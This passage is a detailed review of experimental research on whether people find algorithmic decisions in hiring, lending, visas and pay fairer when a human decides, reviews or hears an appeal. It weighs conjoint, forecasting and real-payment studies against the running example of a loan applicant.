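The human's role made surprisingly little difference. Job seekers preferred a human who decides every case to one who sees only the applicants that the AI has passed, but only by 3.0 points. In an exploratory analysis, this margin did not grow as the AI made more mistakes (a change of 0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −2.6 to 3.6), although access to a person should then have become more useful.

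The vignette experiments left open whether people care about a human's authority to decide or about the share of files that the human reads. The screening version kept about nine-tenths of the benefit even though the human may read only a minority of the files, which suggests that people care about authority. However, both descriptions ended with the words "human decides", and respondents may have relied on those words alone.

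None of the systems had a person who only supervised, so the result is compatible with Yurrita and colleagues' finding that supervision did not make a loan decision seem fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own effect may have been so large because of this difference in roles and because they asked for a choice rather than a fairness rating.

### Whether human involvement matters more when errors are common

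Wang and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test the error-correction theory, which predicts that applicants will value an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes. If an appeal corrects a fixed share of wrongful rejections and applicants value it only for that, its effect on choice should triple when the error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

At an error rate of 10%, an appeal raised the probability of choice by 15.0 points. If its value grew in proportion to errors, tripling the error rate would have added another 30 points. The actual change was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. The researchers had decided in advance to treat changes of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible, and the whole interval falls within that range, so the value of an appeal hardly changed. Even at the upper end of the interval, no more than about 7% of the appeal's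 value could have grown in proportion to errors on the same assumptions, which is little support for the theory in this simple form.

The opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit also passed the equivalence test, but human involvement did not. Its effect fell by 4.6 points as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, with an interval from −6.7 to −2.5. This interval extends past the test's lower bound of −5, so the experiment can't establish that the effect stayed the same. However, the error-correction theory predicts that the effect would rise with the error rate, so the failed test does not support the theory.

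The fall may also result from measuring the effect in percentage points. Based on a calculation from the published averages, respondents chose about 74% of systems with a human and 45% of those without one when the error rate was 10%, and about 44% and 20% when it was 30%. The gap in percentage points narrowed, but at the higher error rate the odds of choosing a system with a human were still more than three times the odds of choosing one without. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a scale based on odds, the change was not significant (*p* = 0.21), and they do not conclude that people care less about human involvement when a system makes more errors.

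These results are a serious problem for the idea that people want procedural protections only because they correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues claim no more than that, and give several reasons for caution. The description of the appeal did not include how often it succeeded. An applicant may suspect that an employer who wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people will handle appeals just as badly, in which case more errors would make an appeal both more necessary and less useful. Others may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. Even the best systems in the experiment rejected one in ten qualified applicants, so there were still many mistakes for an appeal to correct.

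The stated error rate is ambiguous when a human makes the decision. It could describe the AI's suggestions, some of which the human will correct, or the human's final decisions. Respondents who assumed the latter had no reason to think that a human would reduce errors further, so they must have preferred a human for another reason. For these respondents, the comparison measures how much they value human involvement apart from accuracy. It can't show how much more they would have valued a human whom they expected to catch mistakes.

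Respondents may also not have thought through how each system would work. An applicant who can request a human evaluation from the start loses much less when the AI decides alone by default, so the opt-out should have added less to systems that already had a human decision-maker. It added as much to those systems as to systems without one (a difference of zero, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 2.1 points). Respondents may instead have counted attractive features. If so, the value they placed on an appeal would have stayed constant whatever they believed about errors, and the test would be less informative about their motives than its narrow intervals suggest.

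If the result does reflect how people think, it favours the theories about standing and accountability over the one about correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that people would show this pattern whether they wanted standing, cared about dignity or distrusted unaccountable systems, and their experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Smaller effects for visas and parking permits

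An earlier conjoint experiment, *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), found that human involvement mattered much less. It surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Respondents compared systems for processing work visas and then residents' parking permits. For half of them, officials had little discretion over who got a parking permit, and for the other half, officials had a great deal. The systems differed in how much of the decision an algorithm made (from 25% to 100%), the algorithm's accuracy, the cost, the right of appeal and other features.

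The table shows the effects on the probability of choice, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share rises from none to 25% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
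| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Only one effect of human involvement is significant at the 5% level, that of a 75% human share in visa decisions. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred to limit the human share to 25% when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. The evidence for this preference is weak, since the 4-point gain at 25% is significant only at the 10% level, though it would make sense if residents feared favouritism.

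The two experiments included almost the same improvement in accuracy, 20 percentage points for job seekers and 19 for visa decisions. In the job-seeker experiment, involving a human had about as much effect as the improvement in accuracy. In the visa experiment, raising the human share from zero to 75% had less than a quarter of the effect of the improvement in accuracy.

The wording probably explains a good deal of the difference. Every version of the permit system, including the one in which the algorithm made 100% of the decision, began by stating that "an administrator processes the application", so every option respondents saw involved a human. It is also hard to picture what an official who makes 50% of a decision does, whereas "AI decides alone" is much clearer. The stakes may matter too, since being wrongly refused a parking permit is less serious than being wrongly refused a job,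 which can deprive someone of a livelihood. But the effect was also small for a work visa, which is a serious matter.

Another possible explanation is that job seekers were judging decisions about themselves, while British residents were judging other people's visa applications. Respondents also judged decisions about others in a conjoint experiment by Bansak and Paulson (2024), which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that people often prefer human decision-makers but that this can depend on performance and context. The permit experiment gives no sign that being personally affected increases demand for a human, because the effect was no larger for parking permits, which respondents might need themselves, than for visas.

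In the visa task, respondents who generally preferred dealing with officials in person or by phone chose 47% of the systems with no human share and 54% of those with a 75% human share. Respondents who preferred using an app were largely indifferent to the human share. A modest average effect can therefore hide a stronger preference for human involvement in one group.

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether a larger human share in the decision would make up for a less accurate algorithm, and found no consistent sign that it did. This evidence is weaker than the hiring experiment's because the margins of error were around 4 to 6 points and the researchers did not run an equivalence test. It also raises the same doubt about how respondents made their choices. An algorithm's accuracy should matter much less when it makes only a quarter of the decision, but respondents cared about it roughly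 as much as when it made the whole decision.

### From choices to fairness

Horvath and colleagues asked respondents both to choose between systems and to rate how fair they were. Human involvement affected the fairness ratings even less than it affected the choices. For visa decisions, a 75% human share slightly raised perceived fairness, but the gain was not significant at the 5% level and was less than a fifth of the gain from raising the algorithm's accuracy to 99%. For parking permits, no level of human involvement produced a detectable gain.

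A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large effect. If every job seeker thought a human only a little better than an AI, all of them would choose the human when the other features were equal, even though they would rate the two systems almost the same. Wang and colleagues also asked how acceptable each system was on a five-point scale, and the features came out in a similar order, so the ranking does not depend on the forced choice. But neither question measured fairness, so a preference of nearly 30 points for a human doesn't imply a comparable gain in perceived fairness.

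The side-by-side comparison may also have enlarged the effect of human involvement. Two online experiments by Binns and colleagues suggest this, although they tested styles of explanation. The style made little difference to how just 325 people thought the decisions were when each person saw only one. Another 65 people saw several styles applied to the same person, and their judgments did differ by style. If human involvement works the same way, it would affect Kim's view of a single rejection much less than it affected the job seekers' choices.

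## Who should review a contested decision

The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an appeal, but they could appeal only to a human, so the result doesn't show whether another kind of reviewer would have done as well. If Kim complains, the bank could give the file to the officer who refused the loan, to a colleague, to someone outside the bank or to a second computer system. It could also have someone check the decision before sending it, so that Kim has less reason to complain.

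*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, 2021) analysed submissions about Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Some called for human review, but the submissions also raised concerns that human reviewers can be biased, cost money and may not keep up with the number of decisions a computer makes. One alternative was review by a third party's algorithm.

### Reviewer, participation and speed

*What's the appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) combined a conjoint experiment with a survey. The reviews differed in who carried them out, whether the person affected could take part and how long they took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and in the survey they judged human review with participation to be the fairest. According to Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the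 reviewer's identity. A bank that replaced an algorithmic reviewer with a person could therefore make its appeal process less popular if the person took two months and didn't consult the applicant.

Such a ranking depends on the options in the experiment. Conjoint researchers often measure a feature's importance by the gap in appeal between its best and worst versions:

importance of a feature = its gap ÷ the sum of the gaps for all features

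Suppose, as an invented example, that reviews take between a day and six weeks, and the gap is 1.0 for the reviewer, 1.4 for participation and 1.6 for speed. Speed then ranks first with 40% of the total, and the reviewer ranks last with 25%. If the slowest review took only a week, the gap for speed might shrink to 0.8. Speed would then rank last with 25%, and the reviewer's share would rise to 31%, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The reviewer's identity can therefore rank below speed and still matter a good deal.

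The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues can't separate the effect of who reviews the decision from the effect of whether the reviewer accepts new information, because its human reviewer reread the old file while its algorithmic reviewer accepted new information.

The reviewer's independence may matter too, because someone who asks for a human may really want a reviewer with no reason to defend the first decision. An outside company's algorithm might satisfy that wish better than a bank employee would.

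### Why people want to influence the reviewer

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because a person seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In their account, people want this control over the process to improve their chance of a favourable outcome. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interaction with the reviewer also mattered, because it gave people influence and ensured understanding.

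If this is right, people might accept an algorithmic reviewer that gave them as much control as a human reviewer does. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) quotes the communication researcher Gabi Schaap on research in which humans and computer systems were presented in the same way, and people preferred whichever method gave them the greatest benefit or the most control. Software that asked Kim about a misread payslip and changed the result could meet some of the demand for a human reviewer.

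The study of desire for control is limited as a test of the explanation because researchers can't randomly assign personality traits. People who want more control may also trust computers less, or may think that human experts know things an algorithm doesn't. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) treats a desire for agency as one of five mechanisms behind the preference for humans. A more informative study would vary how open the reviewer is to influence and see whether the preference changes.

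#### A fair hearing or a better chance

Under this explanation, applicants who hope to win the reviewer over with charm, persistence or a sad story may call human review fairer mainly because it gives them a better chance. They want unequal treatment, which breaks Leventhal's rules of consistency and bias suppression. They would presumably not want the same reviewer to hear a rival's appeal for the last place.

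But influence can also make a decision more accurate. If Kim tells the reviewer that the bank's figures leave out regular overtime, Kim is trying to get the loan by supplying a relevant fact. Thibaut and Walker thought this kind of influence was part of what made a procedure fair. Someone who believes the bank made a mistake also has no reason to distinguish the favourable result from the right one. The finding about interaction supports this reply, since it concerned understanding as well as influence.

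When Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people what made a review fair, the answers included the best chance of a favourable outcome, but also dignity and a full and accurate understanding of the person's situation. Self-interest can't easily explain why onlookers want human involvement. Most of the ratings Hermstrüwer and Langenbach collected came from people judging procedures for others, and those people still preferred a person to analyse every case.

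In the hearing experiment, undergraduates valued influence even when the decision was not binding, which also counts against a purely selfish motive. People seem to prefer a human reviewer partly because they want a fair hearing and partly because they want to win. The relative strength of these motives is unknown, and it probably differs between applicants who have evidence of a mistake and those who don't.

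In the hiring experiment, job seekers did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes. This is a problem for the theory that people want an appeal to correct errors, but much less of one for the theory that they want to influence the reviewer. Job seekers trying to improve their own chances would value an appeal more as mistakes increased only if they expected an accurate system to give them the job. When a hundred people apply for one job, 99 of them fail however accurate the system is, and any of the 99 might like a chance to persuade somebody.

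Researchers could distinguish a desire for accuracy from a desire for an advantage by asking people to choose a reviewer for a competitor's appeal as well as their own. People who want accuracy should choose the same reviewer both times, while those who want an advantage should choose a human they might persuade for their own appeal and the algorithm for the competitor's.

### Review before or after the decision takes effect

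Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that humans review an algorithm's decisions only on appeal. Their examples are mostly medical. A system that ranks patients waiting for a kidney may sensibly take into account the distance between donor and recipient. But Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might decide a patient there deserves an exception. Appeals let people consider such cases without reading every file, and they may reveal information that the developers should add to the system.

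Cohen and colleagues also argue that involving a human in the initial decision can often make it worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes a similar argument against human appeals. It cites evidence, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This objection is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the algorithm had. It is weaker when the applicant supplies new information, and Cohen and colleagues' case for appeals depends heavily on applicants doing so.

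#### What an applicant gains from each

An applicant who mainly wants a favourable result has good reason to prefer an appeal. Suppose a system approves a share *p* of applicants, and a human reviewer would reverse a share *a* of its rejections and a share *b* of its approvals. If the reviewer checks every decision before the bank sends it, the share of applicants who end up with a loan is

before = *p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

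If the reviewer sees only appeals, and a share *q* of rejected applicants appeal, it is

after = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *a*

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 applicants, with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Files a person reads | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 600 |
| Review of every decision beforehand | 1,000 | 620 |
| Appeal, all rejected applicants use it | 400 | 680 |
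| Appeal, a quarter of rejected applicants use it | 100 | 620 |

An applicant who would certainly appeal a denial has a 68% chance of getting a loan with an appeal and a 62% chance with review beforehand, because a reviewer on appeal can't take away an approval. An applicant who would never appeal does slightly better with review beforehand. The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way at both stages and that applicants who appeal have cases as strong as those of applicants who don't.

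More approvals do not make a procedure fairer. Some of the 60 approvals that a prior reviewer would reverse may be mistakes, and an appeal system would leave them in place because approved applicants don't appeal. The lender bears the cost of a mistaken loan, but giving one person a kidney or a university place by mistake deprives someone else of it. In those cases, the argument that prior review is fair is stronger than the applicant's own chances of approval suggest.

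#### What people choose

Three of the people who proposed human appeals also helped test how people react to the proposal. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues presented 295 people with a hypothetical loan application and two kinds of bank. One bank used human oversight before the applicant received its decision, and the other used it afterwards, on appeal. The first decision-maker was a human for some participants and an algorithm for others. Xia and colleagues conclude that aversion to algorithms leads people to prefer oversight beforehand, although by the calculation above, anyone willing to appeal should prefer it afterwards.

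Either the participants did not notice the advantage of an appeal, or they wanted something other than the best chance of a loan. A second experiment, with 974 people, tested the first possibility. Half of the versions explained that a human revision could help an applicant but could also hurt, especially if the initial decision was favourable. Participants then rated their preference on a seven-point scale. Xia and colleagues report that the explanation could nudge people towards an appeal. Its effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm decided first (*F* = 18.69, *p* < 0.001), but this interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers.

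The shift suggests that some people had overlooked the risk to a favourable decision and cared about it once they were told. That fits the theory that people want control in order to get a good result. But the explanation included a drawback of human revision and left out the delay and effort of an appeal, so a more balanced description might have moved people less. The participants were also choosing between banks, not rating fairness.

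Neither experiment varied whether the first decision was favourable. Xia and colleagues mentioned a favourable decision only in the explanation, so their results don't show how preferences differ between people who have just lost and people who have just won. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies that give some indirect evidence. Consumers reacted less positively to a favourable decision about themselves when an algorithm made it than when a human did, apparently because people find it easier to take personal credit for an acceptance when a human grants it. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. Involving a human in the initial decision may therefore most benefit successful applicants, who have no need to appeal. However, these studies compared human and algorithmic decision-makers and did not test reviewers.

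The preferred timing may also depend on whether an applicant gets another chance. Cohen and colleagues describe fertility patients whose clinic uses an algorithm to choose which embryo to implant. A young patient who can try another cycle of treatment may be content with the algorithm's choice. An older patient with few eggs left may badly want to appeal to an embryologist. Brookings likewise reports that people are more inclined to want a human decision-maker when the stakes are higher.

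#### Who uses an appeal

In the invented example, the appeal produces more loans than prior review only if more than a quarter of rejected applicants use it. Cohen and colleagues consider several ways to discourage weak appeals, including a flat fee, a penalty for frivolous cases and a panel that chooses which cases to hear. Each would save reviewers' time but could deter people with good cases and little money. The researchers therefore also suggest free assistants, modelled on public defenders, and a payment to appellants who win.

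These choices could affect perceived fairness as much as the reviewer's identity does. An applicant who must pay to reach a human may feel that the bank is selling a right, and one whose case the panel declines to hear has a right to appeal but gets no review. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence directly compares ways of involving a human. Their claim that appeals give people more trust and control is based partly on older research into procedures that did not involve AI.

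### When a human has already decided

If a loan officer used an automated score to decide on Kim's loan, a human has already considered the case, and an appeal would bring in a second person. People who want an appeal only so that a human will look at their case should value this appeal much less.

The hiring experiment found no such drop. Wang and colleagues estimate that an appeal raised the probability of choice by 2.5 percentage points more when a human was already involved than when the AI decided alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.7). The average effect implies increases of roughly 14 points with the AI alone and 16 with a human. The difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the analysis on a scale based on odds (*p* = 0.31), so it is weak evidence that two humans reinforce each other, but better evidence that a human in the original decision does not make a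 human appeal redundant.

Even that conclusion needs care, because Wang and colleagues counted a system as having a human if the AI screened applicants and a human chose among those who passed. An applicant who failed the screen would first meet a human on appeal. The relevant comparison for Kim is with systems in which a human decided every case, and anyone could calculate it from the public data. Respondents may also have just been counting attractive features.

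Court appeals are a precedent for valuing a second human decision. In the American federal system, which Cohen and colleagues use as their model, a losing party can appeal a judge's decision to a panel of three other judges. A human has already decided the case, but the appeal brings in different people and sometimes a specialised court. Kim might similarly value a reviewer who is independent of the first officer, or who knows more about irregular incomes.

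The second reviewer's instructions also matter. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between reviewers who decide the case afresh and those who correct only clear errors. When accuracy is the only issue and the AI may be better than a human, they suggest correcting only clear errors. When the system may be unfair, they suggest starting afresh. An applicant who expects a new decision could easily mistake a review for clear errors for a token one, because the reviewer may examine the file carefully and still leave a doubtful rejection in place.

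Starting afresh is also difficult. In two experiments on legal judgements, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who gave a verdict before seeing an incorrect AI assessment stayed closer to the testimony than people who saw the assessment first. A colleague's verdict might have a similar influence. Hiding the first result from an appeal reviewer would not help much, because only rejected applicants appeal and the reviewer could infer the result. A bank could prevent this by mixing approved applications with the appeals and removing the original results from all of them. Kim would not know the bank had done this unless the bank explained it.

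## Experiments with money or work at stake

Nearly all the preferences for human review described so far had no consequences for the people who expressed them. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment never went through the hiring systems they chose, and the people who picked a bank in Xia and colleagues' experiment never applied for a loan there. Other researchers pay participants according to the outcome, so that a careless or insincere answer costs them money. But the experiments that let someone adjust an algorithm's output usually give that role to the participant, who is using the algorithm rather than being judged by it.

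### Control over one's own forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three such experiments for *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: People Will Use Imperfect Algorithms If They Can (Even Slightly) Modify Them*. Participants saw nine facts, such as region and favourite subject, about each of 20 real American high-school students and forecast the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. They could use a statistical model, but they learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. In the first experiment, participants received $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error.

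The first experiment had 288 participants and took place in a university laboratory. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

The second experiment varied the size of the adjustment. It involved 816 Mechanical Turk workers, who could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents.

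| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Slight control raised use of the model about as much as greater control did. Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles does little when it is off by 17.5, so a wish to correct mistakes hardly explains the result. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not a lot. With about 200 people in each group, the difference in use between those allowed the smallest and largest adjustments has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so people may still care somewhat about how much they can adjust. But the increase of about 20 points from no control to slight control is too large to attribute to chance.

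In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with an assigned method, then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and people who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were no less satisfied than people who could adjust them freely. After learning how far off their first forecasts had been, more than 80% of each group still chose to use the model in some way. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). People who could adjust freely were off by 20.3, and people who did not use the model were off by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods for this round, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap.

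The appeal of control extends to forecasts made by people. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, the option of a 5-percentile adjustment raised use of the algorithm from 46% to 69% and use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The odds of use rose by a factor of about 2.6 in both cases.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland but instead let them choose between an estimate from the model and one from another person. Participants knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate as it stood, while the other could change it first. The researchers picked one forecast at random and paid up to 15 Swiss francs if it was close.

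Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when delegation was complete, and the share was 7 points higher when they could adjust the estimate. This gain is less certain than one would infer from its *p*-value of 0.01, because each person chose four times and a test gives about that *p*-value if it treats all 1,168 choices as independent. The margin of error is 5.5 points if the choices were independent, but it could be as much as 11 if people mostly repeated their first choice. The choices also had different consequences, since people who could adjust the estimate had only a 60% chance of getting the source they had picked, while the others always got theirs.

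The adjustments made the forecasts worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles under complete delegation and 18.0 when people could intervene, a difference worth about a third of a franc under the payment rule. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they changed 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. They had little chance of spotting the bad estimates because they had no information that the model lacked and received no feedback, whereas a reviewer who can phone Kim about a payslip has a better chance of finding an error.

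Sele and Chugunova also asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and more than 30% of participants answered 100. They may have been willing to sacrifice some accuracy for human oversight, or they may not have realised that oversight could reduce accuracy. The experiment doesn't show which is true, because nobody told participants that their own changes had made the decisions less accurate.

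### A stranger's control

In all these experiments, the participant is the human reviewer. Participants who distrust a forecast can change it, and they collect the bonus themselves. A loan applicant has no such power when a bank employee reviews the application. The results therefore show that people like having control themselves, but leave open whether they value a stranger's review.

Newman and colleagues' experiment on bonuses suggests that it matters who adjusts the algorithm's figures. Letting an HR team change them by up to 10% did little to improve the algorithm's fairness ratings. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, letting participants make the adjustments themselves, by up to 10 percentiles, more than doubled use of the model. The comparison is rough because one experiment measured fairness and the other measured use.

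The forecasting experiments also give little sign that people value a stranger's judgement for its own sake. Only 21% of participants would use another person's forecasts unchanged, and participants in the Swiss experiment chose the model over an equally accurate person about two-thirds of the time. However, these strangers were ordinary participants in an earlier study, and people might value an experienced loan officer's judgement more.

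No bank will let Kim add two points to a credit score. The closest equivalent it could offer is process control, such as a chance to correct the payslip. The forecasting results therefore give more support to an appeal in which Kim can take part than to a second review by an employee. Even this inference is weak, because the forecasters were paid for accuracy, while Kim wants to get the loan.

A direct test would have to vary whether the participant, a stranger or nobody could adjust the algorithm's forecasts, while the participant still received the bonus. Neither research team tested the condition with a stranger.

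### Participants whose earnings someone else decides

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) had participants earn tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, then matched them in pairs. Either a person or an algorithm decided whether to redistribute each pair's tokens. The researchers later exchanged the tokens from one randomly chosen round for euros. The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm imitated 506 people's answers about what a fair distribution would be.

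Some sessions let the pairs choose who would decide, and participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. The 192 participants in these sessions each chose six times, but the majority would be clear even if each person counted only once. Still, participants tended to like the algorithm's decisions less. Across all sessions, satisfaction was 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale when a person had decided, and perceived fairness was 0.12 points higher, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. In the sessions that offered a choice, a comparison based on participants who experienced both kinds of decision-maker also favored human decisions, by a significant 0.25 points for satisfaction and by 0.24 for fairness, which fell just short of significance. Chugunova and Luhan call the decisions equally fair in one passage and the algorithm's less fair in another, and their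 estimates are compatible with either.

These estimates adjust for a flaw in the algorithm. It considered each type of token separately, so it sometimes redistributed what people had earned by effort but not what they had won by luck. About 12% of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 5% of the human ones. Such decisions scored about 1.4 points lower for fairness, so without the adjustment the algorithm would be roughly another 0.1 points behind on average.

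People's choice of decision-maker is therefore not a good measure of perceived fairness, even when real money is at stake. They may choose an algorithm because of what they expect from it and then judge it by what it does. Having the choice also did not make the decisions seem fairer (the estimated effect was −0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.25). People may care less about controlling who decides than about controlling the result.

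The redistribution experiment had no mixed arrangement. A person decided or the algorithm did, and nobody checked the algorithm's decisions.

A field experiment on Mechanical Turk in February 2023 had the same limitation. The researchers invited 2,375 American workers to do further work after a survey, and 1,502 completed the final stage. One job, rating comments, paid $3, and the other, cataloguing short texts, paid $1. The researchers then told workers which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named team member had made the decision. In reality, the assignment was random and the work was identical.

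Workers who read that an algorithm had decided their assignment were less satisfied with it and put less effort into the job. More than a third of the workers commented on the decision, and most of those who did had missed out on the better-paid job. Some objected that an algorithm could not know them personally, but others made the same complaint about the team member. People apparently don't associate being overlooked as an individual only with machines, although a few comments can't show how common either complaint was.

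That experiment mainly tested whether working under an algorithm would change people's support for algorithms in public policy, and it found no change. The researchers measured workers' satisfaction with the assignment but not how fair they thought it was. As in the redistribution experiment, no human checked the algorithm's decisions, so the lower satisfaction shows only how people reacted to an algorithm in place of a person.

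Several other experiments with real payments compare a human with an algorithm. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, workers chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them and a rival for a job. They generally preferred the manager, but chose the algorithm more often when they knew that it ignored gender. In the redistribution experiment, the chance of favouritism made no difference to the choice, perhaps because the groups were based on whether people preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky, and few people expect to be treated worse for such a preference.

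*OK Computer* measured how much workers on an online platform would pay for a human or an algorithmic evaluation. The workers thought human recruiters were more prone to error than algorithmic ones, even though both had the same information. Most respondents in the RAND survey, who read about decisions that had gone badly, took the opposite view. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an experimenter or an algorithm could check whether participants had honestly reported the number on a card, and could cut their payout if they had not. These experiments had real consequences for participants, but they bear on human review only indirectly.

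### People who work alongside an AI

The largest experiment with real consequences combined AI interviews with human hiring decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in all three groups.

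Applicants rated the interview similarly whether a person or the AI conducted it, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports, possibly because it was more convenient. A person made the decision for every applicant, so although these results fit the idea that people accept automation in the early stages if a person decides, they can't show whether that was why applicants accepted the AI. Testing this would have required another group for whom the AI also made the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cautions that the results come from one provider and one type of job, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical problems.

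Far fewer experiments have a person actually review an algorithm's judgement about participants' pay. The closest recent example is *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. The manager was a skilled player, a skilled player who first saw an AI's recommendation, or one of two AI systems. One AI followed rules about progress in the game, and the other had learned from people's assessments of recorded games.

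Workers rated the fairness of each evaluation on six items adapted from Colquitt's scale. The table compares each group with the workers who had an unaided human manager. The fairness estimates appear to be in standard deviations.

| Manager | Average bonus per round | Difference in perceived fairness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | | |
| Human with AI recommendations | 26 cents | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.01 |
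| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 0.00 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| AI trained on people's assessments | 11 cents | −0.41 | −0.70 to −0.11 |

The managers who received recommendations rated 31% of performances as advanced, compared with 46% for unaided managers and 1% for the AI that advised them, so they did not simply copy the AI when making decisions about real pay. But the workers didn't know about the AI. In both human groups, they saw a human figure labeled "Your manager is a human player", so the lower fairness estimate must come from the ratings themselves or from chance. The experiment therefore does not test whether people value a reviewer they know about.

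The experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests a risk in putting a person's name on an automated decision. Workers with a human manager thought an evaluation much less fair if it rated them below their own view of their skill. A disappointing evaluation made less difference when it came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see disrespect in an impersonal system. When a human delivered evaluations that the AI had influenced, perceived fairness again depended on whether workers got the rating they expected. If loan applicants react the same way, they might resent an automated rejection more when a loan officer signs it.

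That is only a possibility. Being rated by an AI does not always soften workers' reactions to disappointing ratings, since the second AI did not have this effect and seemed less fair overall. The participants were also mostly young men who played Minecraft, and they worked for about 40 minutes, which is very different from applying for a mortgage.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have told some participants, but not others, that a person had reviewed an algorithm's decision about their pay. The Minecraft workplace could be used for such an experiment. A person could review the AI's ratings of all the workers, and a randomly chosen half of the workers would be told about the review. Both groups would get equally good ratings on average, so any difference in perceived fairness would come from knowing about the reviewer. The experiment would need many more players, though. With about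 95 workers in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results imply that a reviewer who looks at some cases improves perceived fairness by only about 0.13 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the experiment would need more than 900 workers in each group.

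## Blame and liability when a reviewed decision is wrong

Suppose the bank's system misreads Kim's payslip, an employee approves the rejection without noticing, and Kim loses a house as a result. Asking who is responsible can then mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally responsible.

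Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. If the bank sends no rejection without an employee's approval, the employee helped cause Kim's rejection, even if the approval took two seconds. So did the software's error, and perhaps the manager who set the employee's quota.

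Blame is the criticism that someone could and should have acted differently. Liability concerns who must compensate Kim or face a penalty, and the law can make an employer liable for an employee's mistake. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision. Kim might want the bank to explain and correct the rejection without wanting anyone punished, but the bank might instead dismiss the employee without explaining the rejection.

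### The moral crumple zone

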